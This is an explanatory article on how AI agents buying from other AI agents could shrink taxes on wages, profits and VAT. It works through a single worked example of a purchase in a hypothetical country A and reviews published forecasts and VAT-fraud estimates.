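# Tax base erosion when AI agents transact mainly with other AI agents

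## The taxes, the agents and the example used throughout

A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, company profits, property or consumer spending. It erodes when it shrinks relative to the size of the economy. Tax lawyers mostly use the term "tax base erosion" for multinational companies moving profits to low-tax countries, but the spread of AI agents could also erode a tax base. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps and can buy, sell or pay on behalf of a person or firm. If agents do work that companies once paid staff to do, and buy most of what they need from other agents, less of the economy passes through the wages and household purchases that governments now tax.

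Economists disagree about how serious this is. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe a decline in two stages. Labour income shrinks first, while people remain the main consumers. Later, AI systems use a growing share of output for purposes other than human consumption, and taxes on consumption weaken as well. But Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy institute, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that income and consumption will still exist, so governments can still tax them. He may well be right about the world as a whole, but a single government can lose revenue even if total income doesn't fall, because the income may end up in another country.

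### What governments tax

Workers pay income tax on their wages and often a social security contribution, and the employer pays a contribution or payroll tax on top. Economists add these together and compare the total with labour cost, which is the gross wage plus the employer's taxes and contributions. The gap between labour cost and take-home pay is called the tax wedge.

Consumption taxes are meant to tax final use, meaning what people buy for themselves. A retail sales tax is collected once, at the till, while a value added tax (VAT) is collected in stages. Each business adds VAT to its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and sends the tax office the difference. At a 20 percent rate, a bakery that buys ingredients for 100 and sells bread for 300 charges its customers 60 in VAT, deducts the 20 it paid its suppliers, and hands over 40. The ingredients were an intermediate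 use, a purchase made in order to produce something for sale, and the deduction removes the tax on them. The customers who eat the bread get no deduction, so the full 60 remains as tax on their purchases.

Corporate income tax is charged on profit, which is revenue less deductible costs such as wages, materials and bought-in services. A deductible payment from one company to another therefore lowers the payer's tax base and raises the recipient's. This matters little if both companies are in the same country, but if the recipient is abroad, that part of the tax base moves to another country.

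Property taxes cover land and buildings, and in the usual international classification also wealth, inheritances and some transfers of assets.

The person who hands over a tax is often not the one who bears it. Employers send in the tax on their workers' wages, but workers bear some or all of it through lower pay. The OECD's *Consumption tax revenue* (2024) defines VAT as a tax "collected -but not borne- by businesses", but adds that a seller facing strong competition or reluctant customers may absorb some of the tax out of its own margin. Similarly, AI software could send money to a tax office, as some proposals would have it do, but a person would still bear the cost, whether the software's owner, a customer or a worker.

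Profit also has two parts, the normal return and rent. The normal return is the profit an investor needs to make an investment worthwhile, given its risk. Rent is any profit above that. Korinek and Lockwood strongly emphasize this distinction because a tax on the normal return discourages investment, while a tax on rent doesn't affect the decision to invest.

An ordinary profit tax can deter an investment that a cash-flow tax would not. Suppose investors need a 5 percent return, and a machine that costs 100 will bring in exactly 105 a year later. An ordinary 25 percent profit tax takes 1.25 of the 5 profit, which leaves investors with 3.75 percent, so they don't buy the machine. A cash-flow tax at the same rate lets them deduct the whole 100 immediately. The deduction saves 25 in tax, so they put in only 75. A year later the tax takes a quarter of the 105 and leaves 78.75, a 5 percent return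 on 75, so they buy the machine. If the machine brought in 140, the cash-flow tax would capture a quarter of the rent and investors would still want to buy. As Korinek and Lockwood point out, the tax works only if the government relieves losses as generously as it taxes gains, and a very high profit may be the reward for a gamble that most firms lost. The profits of AI companies are an obvious example of that difficulty.

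### Where the money comes from

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes the standard comparison of tax revenues. Its average member collected 34.1 percent of GDP in tax in 2024, the highest figure on record, according to *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (OECD, 2025). The latest full breakdown is for 2023 and covers all levels of government.

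| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (percent) | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 |
| VAT | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Other taxes on consumption | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.1 |

People pay personal income tax on pensions, dividends and the earnings of their own businesses as well as on wages. To separate these sources, OECD (2025) collected estimates from 29 members. On average, personal income tax raised 8.6 percent of GDP in those countries, with 6.0 points coming from employees' pay and only 0.5 from capital income. If that proportion holds across all OECD members, income tax on employees' pay raises roughly 16.5 percent of all revenue, and adding social security contributions brings the total to about 42 percent. This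 total is a rough guide to how much revenue is exposed if paid work declines, partly because the self-employed pay contributions too. Consumption taxes of every kind supply another 31 percent.

These numbers showed little sign of erosion until 2023. The share of personal income tax that came from employees' pay fell in 19 of the 29 countries between 2011 and 2023, because tax on other income grew faster. But income tax from employees' pay rose relative to GDP, which is the measure that matters for erosion, in 18 of them.

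OECD's *Tax revenue context* reports that taxes on goods and services bring in more than half of revenue on average in low- and middle-income countries, compared with about a third in high-income countries. Poorer countries would therefore lose less revenue directly from a collapse in wages and more from VAT leakage.

The United States, by contrast, is the only OECD member without a VAT, and its federal government relies heavily on taxing people's earnings. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, projected federal revenue of $5.6 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year. It expected $2.75 trillion from individual income taxes, $1.83 trillion from payroll taxes, $418 billion from customs duties and $404 billion from corporate income tax. Payroll taxes would therefore raise about four and a half times as much as corporate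 income tax.

Actual receipts were $5.40 trillion, according to the Treasury figures in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Tariffs account for the shortfall. The Supreme Court struck down many of them, the government paid refunds, and net tariff income was about $173 billion, some $245 billion less than the forecast for customs duties. The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) reported that over the first nine months of the year, receipts from income and payroll taxes grew while corporate tax fell by 24 percent. A shift of income from workers to companies should have the opposite effect, but one year's corporate receipts are weak evidence, and the CBO had already forecast a fall in them.

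### How one agent buys from another

Suppose an agent working for a law firm needs a contract translated. It sends a request over the internet to a translation service, which is also an agent, and the service replies with a price and payment instructions. The law firm's agent checks the price against the budget its owner set, authorises the payment, and repeats the request with proof of payment attached. The service checks the proof and returns the translation. No person is involved in the exchange. In research it commissioned with the data firm Artemis, Visa distinguishes these small purchases, usually worth well under a dollar, from those in which an agent books a flight or manages a subscription for somebody and pays by card much as that person would. Programmers have built new payment systems for the small purchases, such as x402, which the companies Coinbase and Cloudflare started. It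 moves money over blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that can settle a payment for a fraction of a cent. The sums paid through these systems are still tiny. Many agents pay instead through an account that the seller bills every month, and when both agents belong to one corporate group, there may be no payment, only an entry in the group's books. In each case the legal buyer and seller are the people or companies behind the agents, because software cannot own money or owe tax.

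### One purchase, made twice

Suppose a household in country A buys a service, such as a year of bookkeeping or a set of architectural drawings, for 1,000 before VAT. Country A charges VAT at 20 percent, takes 35 percent of labour cost in wage taxes, and taxes corporate profit at 25 percent.

These rates are close to real ones. The average standard VAT rate in the OECD was 19.3 percent in 2024, according to VATupdate's 2024 summary of OECD figures. For a single worker on the average wage, OECD's *Overview* of wage taxes puts the average tax wedge at 35.1 percent of labour cost in 2025, made up of 13.4 points of income tax, 8.1 of employee contributions and 13.5 of employer contributions. The wedge is 52.5 percent in Belgium and 30.0 percent in the United States. The corporate rate is a little high compared with the average statutory rate of 21.2 percent in OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics*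 (2026), which covers a much wider group of countries.

In the human version, people in A do the work. The seller spends 800 on labour and earns a profit of 200. The household pays 1,200 including VAT, and A collects 200 in VAT, 280 in wage taxes and 50 in corporate tax, or 530 in all.

In the agent version, the household buys the same service at the same price, but software does most of the work. Seller S, in country A, spends only 100 on labour. It pays 850 to M, a company in country B that owns the AI model, and makes a profit of 50. M pays 250 to D, a data centre operator in country C, and makes a profit of 600. D has costs of 200 and makes a profit of 50.

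| Country A collects | Human version | Agent version |
|---|---|---|
| VAT | 200 | 200 |
| Wage taxes | 280 | 35 |
| Corporate tax | 50 | 12.5 |
| Total | 530 | 247.5 |

Revenue in A falls by 282.5, or 53 percent, even though the purchase looks the same to the household. VAT revenue stays at 200, because S deducts the VAT it owes on the service it imports from M, and the VAT on the final sale is unchanged. VAT therefore rises from 38 percent of what A collects to 81 percent. A country with the same wage and profit taxes but no consumption tax would see its revenue fall from 330 to 47.5.

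The loss has two causes, which call for different remedies. The first is where profit arises. Profit along the whole chain has risen from 200 to 700, but 650 of it is in B and C. If A could tax that 650 at 25 percent, it would collect another 162.5, a little more than half of what it has lost. Its total would then be 410, still 120 less than in the human version. That remaining gap comes from the second cause, the fall in labour cost, and would exist even if every company in the chain were in A. Labour cost has fallen by 700, which removes 245 of wage tax, while profit has risen by only 500, which would add back 125 at the lower corporate rate.

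The example assumes that A charges no withholding tax (a tax the payer deducts from a payment, usually one going abroad) on the 850, and no special tax on digital companies. It also doesn't separate rent from the rest of M's 600 profit. If M spent heavily to train its model, part of that profit is the normal return on the outlay, and a tax aimed at rent would raise less than it would if all 600 were rent. Finally, the example leaves out the later spending of the people who used to do the work. They took home 520 of the 800 in labour cost, and if they find no other job they will spend less, so A will lose VAT on purchases that the table doesn't include.

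The least realistic assumption is that the price stays at 1,000. The example fixes it so that any difference in revenue comes from who does the work and where, but competition among sellers of AI services would probably push it down. Suppose the price falls to 600 and the whole cut comes out of M's profit, which drops from 600 to 200. VAT on the purchase falls from 200 to 120, and the household has 480 left over from the 1,200 it used to pay. If it spends that money on other things that carry VAT, A gets the missing 80 back. If people in A also produce them, with the same mix of wages and profit as in the human version, A collects a further 132 in wage and corporate taxes, bringing its total to 379.5. A lower price thus moves income from M's owners in B to a consumer in A, where A can tax it. Saving the money would delay the gain, and spending it on imports or VAT-exempt goods would shrink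 it. Tax revenue in countries that buy from AI companies therefore depends a good deal on how far those companies can keep prices above their costs.

### Three tests

The agent version is only one way to arrange the chain behind the household's purchase. When most of the links are software, companies can rearrange them at little cost, and a tax that works for one arrangement may fail for another. Three changes to the chain, none of which alters the household's purchase or its price, show how well a tax would still work.

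One change is to add machine-to-machine steps. S might buy from an agent that buys from four specialist agents, each of which rents its own model. A turnover tax falls on every sale and gives no deduction for tax paid earlier, so extra steps increase its yield. At 2 percent, it raises 20 when a single company makes and sells the service for 1,000. If three resellers join the chain and each passes the service on at about the same price, it raises 80. The yield quadruples although nobody has produced anything more, which fails the test just as a collapse in yield would. The tax also gives the resellers a strong reason to merge.

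Steps can also move inside one corporate group. If S and M have the same parent company, the 850 becomes a transfer price, the price one company in a group charges another. The parent has some freedom in setting it. If it chooses 900, S makes no profit and A's corporate tax on the sale falls from 12.5 to zero, while the group as a whole earns the same as before. Tax rules limit that freedom by requiring the price that unrelated firms would have agreed, which is hard to establish for a service that no unrelated firm sells. Large multinational groups already pay 44.5 percent of corporate tax on average in the 60 jurisdictions that supply the OECD with data, so much of existing revenue depends on transfer prices.

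The last change is that agents can make payments the tax office cannot see. The household's agent might pay a foreign agent directly from a digital wallet that no bank reports on, and A could then lose the whole 200 of VAT. When one business pays another, the payer has a reason to report the payment. Without a record of the 850, S cannot claim the deduction and would owe corporate tax on 900 of profit. The risk in that case is that the company receiving the money does not declare it.

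A tax base holds if none of these three changes affects its yield much. A base can hold and still raise little money. In the agent version, wage taxes bring in 35 however the companies arrange their machines, as long as the added steps replace no more of S's staff. That is an eighth of the 280 that A collected when people did the work.

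## Estimating what taxes on wages lose

Country A's wage taxes fall from 280 to 35 in the example, but that overstates the lost revenue if A can tax the income that replaces the wages. Estimating the loss requires the fall in wages as a share of output, the tax rate on labour, and the tax rate on the replacement income, which may be profit, capital gains or a fee paid abroad. The loss, as a share of output, is the fall in the wage share multiplied by the gap between the two tax rates.

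In the example, 500 of the 700 no longer spent on labour becomes profit, and the data centre spends the other 200 on things like electricity and chips. If every company were in A, corporate tax would replace about half of the lost wage tax. Because the AI company and the data centre are abroad, A recovers nothing. It also loses 37.5 in corporate tax because seller S makes less profit than it did with human staff.

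### What the replacement income pays

The tax rate on capital income is harder to estimate than the rate on wages. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates one for the United States. It uses a rate of about 10 percent for new investments that earn only a normal return. For rents and the returns on existing assets, it uses 28 percent, which combines the 21 percent corporate rate with an effective 9 percent on capital gains. The capital gains rate is low because owners pay only when they sell and heirs owe nothing on gains made before they inherit. The paper assumes that AI income will be split equally between the two categories, which gives 19 percent, and subtracts 4 points for evasion. The resulting 15 percent is well below the 25.9 percent that the top fifth of US households pay in federal tax on average.

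The table applies that rate and two others to country A, where 100 of labour cost used to yield 35 in tax.

| What 100 of labour cost becomes | Tax A collects | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit in A, at 25 percent | 25 | 10 |
| Capital income in A, at the US estimate of 15 percent | 15 | 20 |
| A fee paid abroad, with no withholding tax | 0 | 35 |

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which prepares the UK's official budget forecasts, has done the same calculation for a whole economy. In an illustrative scenario in *Fiscal risks and sustainability*, OBR (2026) assumed that wages and salaries fall from 40 percent of GDP in 2030-31 to 20 percent in 2075-76, with GDP unchanged. It estimated average tax rates of 46 percent on wages and 27 percent on profits. Shifting 20 points of GDP from wages to profits therefore loses 9.2 points of tax and regains 5.4, leaving total tax nearly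 4 points of GDP below the roughly 38 percent it would otherwise have been. If the money instead left the country as untaxed fees, the UK would lose the full 9.2 points.

The 5.4 points are also less secure than the wage taxes they replace, because a corporate group can move profit abroad through its transfer prices.

### The most that a tax on wages can raise

A government could try to make up the loss by taxing the remaining wages more heavily. Korinek and Lockwood worked out the limits of this approach. In their model, output Y is proportional to K^α × L^(1−α), where K is the capital stock, L is labour, and α and 1 − α are the shares of income that go to capital and labour. The tax rate on wages is τ, so people keep a fraction 1 − τ of their pay. If that fraction rises by 1 percent, they supply about ε percent more labour.

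A higher rate takes a larger slice of wages, but people work less, so output shrinks in proportion to (1 − τ)^(ε(1−α)). Revenue is τ × (1 − α) × Y. It peaks when τ equals 1 ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by labour's share of income gives the ceiling:

maximum revenue ÷ Y = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

The calculation holds the capital stock and the consumption tax fixed. The table uses 0.5 as an illustrative value for ε, and 1 to show the effect of a stronger response.

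| Capital share (α) | Revenue at a 35 percent rate (percent of output) | Ceiling, ε = 0.5 | Ceiling, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 21.0 | 46.2 | 37.5 |
| 0.7 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 23.1 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

If the capital share rose from 0.4 to 0.7, a government would have to double its tax rate on wages, from 35 to 70 percent, to keep collecting 21 percent of output. At 0.9, no rate would raise that much. In practice, governments would run into trouble much sooner. With a capital share of 0.4 and ε at 0.5, the tax rate that raises the most revenue is 77 percent, and output at that rate would be about 36 percent lower than with no tax on wages.

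The ceiling is a share of output, and output may grow a lot. Korinek and Lockwood point out that total wages could rise even while labour's share collapses. With ε at 0.5, if the capital share rose from 0.4 to 0.9, output would have to be nearly five times as large for the maximum revenue to stay the same. Korinek and Lockwood expect governments to rely on consumption taxes instead of wage taxes.

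### Why the forecasts disagree

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, modelled an average OECD country for the Windfall Trust, a policy research group. In their account, displaced workers' income shifts to profits, which most OECD countries tax less than wages, to companies based abroad, or to consumers as lower prices. Across six scenarios, cumulative tax revenue over ten years ranges from roughly flat to 15 percent lower. Once they add the cost of supporting displaced workers, the worst case is a 28 percent decline.

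Even the mildest scenario in the Financial Times' *Generating tax revenues in an automated world* assumes that AI displaces 12 percent of workers, such as translators, junior developers and paralegals. Revenue holds up in this scenario because domestic companies and consumers keep most of the gains.

Dynan and her co-authors found a more optimistic result for the US federal budget. They started from CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, and added four AI scenarios. Productivity here means output per unit of labour and capital combined.

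| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, compared with CBO's projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points of GDP lower |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth of households | 49 lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2 percent | Top fifth of households | 49 lower |
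| Capital wins | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the top fifth | 49 lower |

Three of these scenarios tie, with debt falling by 49 points of GDP, and the one in which income moves from labour to capital needs twice as much extra growth to get there. Gordon and Patel therefore misread the projections in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* when they conclude that debt falls most in that scenario. Dynan and colleagues also ran it with the extra income going to both labour and capital in the top fifth, and debt then fell by 94 points. Moving the income to capital costs the budget the difference, 45 points of GDP over three decades.

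Lower debt does not mean that the tax base is healthy. In the shared-gains scenario, 30 of the 39 points of debt reduction come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP, and only 2 come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Pensions already being paid, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let most kinds of spending grow with the economy.

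The tax base can erode while the budget improves. In the scenario where capital's share of income rises, GDP ends up about 35 percent higher than it would have been. Federal taxes averaged 20.6 percent of household income in 2022. If income grew by 35 percent and the government taxed the added income at 15 percent, it would collect about a quarter more money, but the average tax rate would fall to roughly 19 percent.

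The two models also count different losses. Dynan and colleagues apply the lower capital rate only to the extra income from faster growth. They don't subtract the tax lost when existing wages turn into capital income, reasoning that displaced workers might be mostly low-paid and lightly taxed. The Windfall Trust's model starts with that shift from wages to capital income, which accounts for most of the loss in country A. If AI mainly replaces well-paid office workers, Dynan and colleagues' estimate leaves out a large loss.

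Another difference is where the profit goes. Dynan and colleagues leave out trade and other countries, which is more defensible for the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, than for a typical OECD member. Ieong and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that most of the profits go to companies with headquarters abroad. A country whose profits go abroad loses about 35, as in the bottom row of the first table, while one that owns its AI companies loses 10 or 20.

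Even within one country, the price of AI affects how much there is to tax. *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026), a study for the US research institute RAND, compares AI sold by monopolists with AI sold at cost. Under monopoly, most of the lost wages become business profit, but the corporate tax rate would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. If AI is sold at cost, companies make little profit, and falling prices could shrink the economy in money terms. That looks worse than the price cut in the example because Price and Suresh are worried about households that have lost their wages and so spend less, while the household in the example spends what it saves on other things made in A.

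*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, tested several ways AI could affect US deficits, including longer lives and higher defence spending, and found that GDP growth has by far the largest effect on projected deficits. In the OBR scenario, the UK loses about a tenth of all revenue, so GDP would have to be about 11 percent larger for it to collect the same amount. The OBR's central estimate is that AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, or about 2 percent in total. Its highest estimate is 0.8 points a year, or about 8 percent in total.

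Other US forecasts fit this pattern. Using modest growth estimates, Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget* estimates that AI would reduce federal debt by only about $435 billion by 2035. The Budget Lab at Yale fed predictions from economists and technologists into a simple model. Debt levels off as a share of the economy only in the best case, with strong productivity growth and no mass unemployment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The Budget Lab also estimates that rapid growth would raise roughly half as much additional revenue by 2030 if more of the income went to capital, according to Business Report's *AI could boost the economy, but can it help fix America’s debt?*

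### The case that existing taxes will cope

Sceptics think that AI will displace labour slowly enough for economic growth to offset the effect on tax revenue. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Long (2026) calculated how far labour's share would have to fall before US tax revenue dropped in dollars. The calculation starts with a labour share of 57 percent and revenue of $4.7 trillion. Revenue would drop if the share fell to about 52 percent within a year. For revenue to stay below its starting point for ten years, the share would have to fall to about 21 percent. Over the past 73 years it has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year.

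Long taxes labour at 17 percent, well below the 30 percent US tax wedge, which makes the tax system look more resilient than it is. But Long also leaves out the tax on the profits that would replace wages. If capital income is taxed at 15 percent, the two errors roughly cancel out. The bigger problem is that Long measures revenue in dollars. If revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for a decade while the economy grew at about 4 percent a year in nominal terms, it would shrink by about a third relative to GDP, yet Long's test would show no erosion. Meanwhile, public-sector pay, pensions and health costs would keep rising.

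The historical argument is stronger. The OBR estimates that labour's share of UK income has stayed at around 55 percent of GDP since the mid-1980s, even as personal computers and the internet arrived. Its main projection assumes that the share stays constant. It also estimates that over the next ten years AI could substitute for about 10 percent of the UK workforce and complement the work of another 30 percent. Past technologies destroyed jobs too, but higher productivity also created new tasks for people to do. The dispute is mainly about whether that will happen again. If agents can also do most of the new tasks, the historical record is weak evidence that the wage share will hold.

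Gordon and Patel consider mass unemployment less certain than the United States' existing debt problem, and they argue that taxing capital income more effectively would help with both.

### Where the loss would appear first

Labour's share of output in the US nonfarm business sector was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent that quarter with no increase in hours worked, while hourly pay rose by 2.8 percent. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), using a Commerce Department measure of the whole economy, reported that workers will probably end 2026 with under half of US income, which hasn't happened in any other year since 1929. These measures use different definitions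 from Long's 57 percent, so the gap between them isn't a fall in labour's share. A low share also doesn't prove that AI is the cause.

Tax receipts don't yet show a matching loss. US income and payroll tax receipts grew in the first nine months of fiscal 2026. In the UK, the OBR forecast in March 2026 that taxes would rise from 36 to 38 percent of GDP by 2030-31. About two-thirds of the upward revision came from higher share prices, according to Why Media's *OBR forecasts record high tax burden* (2026).

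Rising share prices could hide a good deal of erosion. With a 30 percent tax on labour income and a 15 percent tax on capital income, each point of US GDP that moves from pay to capital reduces revenue by about 0.15 percent of GDP, which is less than 1 percent of federal revenue. Tax on capital gains in a good year could easily offset that loss, so several years of losses could become visible all at once when gains fall.

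The earliest sign would probably be several years in which the tax employers withhold from pay grows more slowly than GDP, particularly in well-paid office work. High earners pay a disproportionate share of income tax, and the OBR's *Income tax* notes that UK receipts from employees bunch towards the end of the financial year because of bonuses. A weak bonus season could therefore come before any fall in employment. Finance and related professional services, among the sectors most exposed to AI, supplied 12.3 percent of all UK tax in 2024, according to City AM's *Britain’s most AI-exposed sectors foot biggest tax bill*.

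In the United States, comparing income tax revenue with payroll tax revenue would help show whose pay is shrinking. Social Security tax stops above an earnings limit, so a loss of highly paid jobs would reduce income tax revenue much more than payroll tax revenue. If ordinary jobs disappeared while top salaries rose, payroll tax revenue would fall first, and income tax revenue might grow.

Corporate tax receipts are a less reliable early signal because companies buying AI equipment can deduct much of the cost quickly. CBO estimates a tax rate of around 6 percent on new equipment investment that earns only a normal return. Receipts could fall during the years of heaviest investment, even if the profits come later.

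A country that imports its AI could miss the loss altogether if it relies on the wage share. In the example, labour cost in A falls by seven-eighths, but labour's share of the income earned in A falls only from 80 to 67 percent, because most of the profit has left the country too. Comparing labour cost with household spending shows the loss more clearly. Labour cost falls from 67 percent of the household's 1,200 to 8 percent, and the lost wages and profit appear in A's trade figures as 850 of imported services.

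## Checking where value added tax and sales taxes leak

Country A loses more than half its revenue when agents take over the work, but VAT on the household's purchase stays at 200. The VAT holds up only if every business in the chain can deduct the VAT on its own purchases and some seller hands over the tax when the household pays. Agents can undermine both conditions.

### How the deductions cancel

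Suppose seller S, AI company M and data centre D are all in A, and count D as the first link in the chain. D sells computing to M for 250, adds 50 of VAT and sends that 50 to the tax office. M sells its service to S for 850 and adds 170 of VAT, but deducts the 50 it paid D, so it sends in 120. S charges the household 200 of VAT, deducts the 170 it paid M and sends in 30. The three payments add up to the 200 charged to the household.

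More companies in the chain make no difference, because the VAT that one company charges is the next company's deduction. If t is the VAT rate and p₁ to pₙ are the prices along a chain of n companies, the tax office collects

t × p₁ + t × (p₂ − p₁) + … + t × (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = t × pₙ

Every price cancels out except the last one, which the household pays. The tax would therefore raise the same 200 with forty agents between the data centre and the household as with two.

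| Arrangement | D sends in | M sends in | S sends in | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies in A | 50 | 120 | 30 | 200 |
| Three resellers between M and S, with no markup | 50 | 120 | 30 | 200 |
| S and M in one group, which sets the price at 900 | 50 | 130 | 20 | 200 |
| M and D abroad | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The last row uses the reverse charge, a rule that makes the buyer declare the VAT instead of the foreign seller. M bills S 850 without VAT. S declares the 170 of VAT and deducts the same amount on the same return, so it pays no net VAT on the import. It then owes the full 200 on its sale to the household.

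VAT therefore holds up when companies add machine-to-machine steps and, as long as the buyer can deduct VAT, when they move steps inside one group. Unseen payments are a greater danger, especially in the last row, where all the revenue depends on one company.

### Why businesses get their VAT back

A government short of money might also want to tax purchases between machines. The standard argument against this comes from the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government able to tax household purchases should not tax business purchases.

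Suppose S can buy one step from a specialist agent for 90 or do it itself at a cost of 100. Without a tax, S buys the step. A 20 percent tax with no deduction raises the specialist's price to 108, so S does the step itself. The economy then uses an extra 10 in resources to produce the same thing, and the government collects nothing from the step. A tax on the household's purchase raises money without changing whether S buys the step or does it itself.

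The result assumes that the government can tax everything households buy, at whatever rates it chooses, and can tax away pure profits. If some final purchases escape tax, a tax on business inputs may be better than no tax at all.

*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), a plain-language companion to the pair's earlier paper, applies the argument to AI. It proposes taxing a consumer's chatbot subscription but not the AI systems a manufacturer or research laboratory uses. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, whose business customers would benefit from that exemption, but the economic argument for it is half a century old.

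Korinek and Lockwood also want consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages shrink. They show that a constant 20 percent tax on consumption has the same effect as a 16.7 percent tax on wages (0.2 ÷ 1.2) plus a one-off 16.7 percent tax on existing wealth. If wages disappear, the part that falls on wealth remains, so someone who lives on dividends from an AI company still pays tax when they spend them.

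A constant consumption tax also does not discourage saving. With a 20 percent tax, a person with 120 can buy goods worth 100 today. If they save the money for a year at 5 percent, they have 126, which buys goods worth 105. Waiting lets them buy 5 percent more, as it would without the tax.

The required rates are high, however. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. The economic damage from a tax grows roughly with the square of its rate, so a 37.5 percent tax would do about three and a half times as much damage as a 20 percent one. Cheating would also be more profitable, since a seller who pocketed the tax on the household's 1,000 purchase would keep 375 instead of 200.

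Critics object that consumption taxes fall hardest on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood reply that a government can tax each person's income minus savings, at rates that rise with the amount, or compensate poorer households through benefits. They also acknowledge that an unexpected increase in consumption taxes partly taxes existing wealth, which would include the savings of retired people who already paid income tax on that money. Their case for consumption taxes holds only while people, not AI systems, use most of what the economy produces.

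### How much VAT already goes missing

The European Union publishes the most detailed estimates of uncollected VAT. Its compliance gap is the VAT due under existing law minus the VAT that governments collect. The gap includes fraud, mistakes and VAT left unpaid by bankrupt companies. Meridian Global Services' *VAT Gap in Europe 2025* puts it at €128 billion in 2023, or 9.5 percent of the VAT due, up from 7.9 percent in 2022. The Brussels Times' *EU faces €200b tax black hole as Commission urges united reforms* (2026) reports that the European Commission put the annual shortfall at about €125 billion in November 2026.

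Countries with similar VAT laws have very different VAT gaps. Bloomberg Tax's *Uncollected VAT in Europe Amounts to €128 Billion, Report Finds* (2025) reports gaps below 5 percent for Finland and Austria and above 20 percent for Romania and Malta. Portugal's gap is about 4 percent, and The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Lets About 900 Million Euros of VAT Slip Away* (2026) credits the country's invoice reporting system for keeping it low. On the household's purchase in A, a 5 percent gap would mean 10 in lost VAT and a 20 percent gap would mean 40. How well a tax office collects VAT may therefore matter as much as the spread of agents.

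The compliance gap is a poor early warning of losses from agents. The 2023 estimate came out in December 2025, so a leak that opened in 2026 might not show up until late 2028. The Commission also revises past estimates. Its 2025 report raised the gaps for 2021 and 2022 by an average of 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points respectively, according to the Tax Foundation, a US research group. And because statisticians work out the VAT due from national accounts, a purchase that no statistic records can be missing from both the VAT due and the VAT collected.

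Legal losses don't appear in the compliance gap because nobody owes the tax. Peeters (2026), in *Developments at EU level for the fight against VAT fraud*, a presentation from the Commission's tax department, puts a separate "actionable" policy gap at €742 billion, almost six times the compliance gap. The actionable gap is the revenue governments give up through exemptions and reduced rates and could in principle recover.

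### Sellers who vanish

If all three companies are in A, S can steal only 30 by disappearing with the VAT it has collected, because it has already paid 170 to M. If M is abroad, S can steal the full 200.

In the human version, S also holds 200 in VAT, since a company pays no VAT on wages and so has nothing to deduct. S spends 800 on labour and earns 200 on the sale. In the agent version, it spends 100 on labour and earns 50, so the VAT passing through its account is four times its profit. Its owners would give up much less by closing it overnight than they would in the human version.

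A company in the middle of the chain can also disappear with the VAT it collects. Suppose a reseller in A imports M's service for 850 under the reverse charge, sells it to S for 850 plus 170 in VAT, and vanishes with the 170. S has paid its bill and deducts the 170, so A collects 30 instead of 200. This is missing-trader fraud, which *VAT Compliance Gap Due to Missing Trader Intra-Community (MTIC) Fraud* estimates cost EU governments between €12.5 billion and €32.8 billion a year from 2010 to 2023, or 9 to 24 percent of the compliance gap. The estimates come partly from differences between what one country records as exports and another as imports. Those trade statistics cover goods, so the estimates offer little guidance on fraud in services such as computing.

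A could stop the reseller's fraud by extending the reverse charge to domestic sales between businesses, because the reseller would then never receive the 170. But A would again rely entirely on the last seller, S, for the whole 200. Under the European Commission's timetable, the EU will partly do this in July 2028 by making the reverse charge mandatory for business purchases from suppliers without a local VAT registration.

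Split payment deals with both kinds of theft. The bank or payment company sends the VAT directly to the tax office, and the seller receives only the price before tax. The Commission's review of what should follow VAT in the Digital Age (ViDA), the reform package the EU adopted in 2025, covers split payment, according to VATupdate's *EU VAT developments beyond the ViDA reforms* (2025). Split payment works only if the money passes through a company that the tax office can reach.

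The clearest sign of a missing trader is a buyer's deduction with no matching declaration from the supplier, and electronic invoicing makes these mismatches easier to spot. Inspectors have also traditionally looked for new companies with fast-growing sales, few staff and no premises. That profile will become less useful because honest businesses run mostly by agents fit it too.
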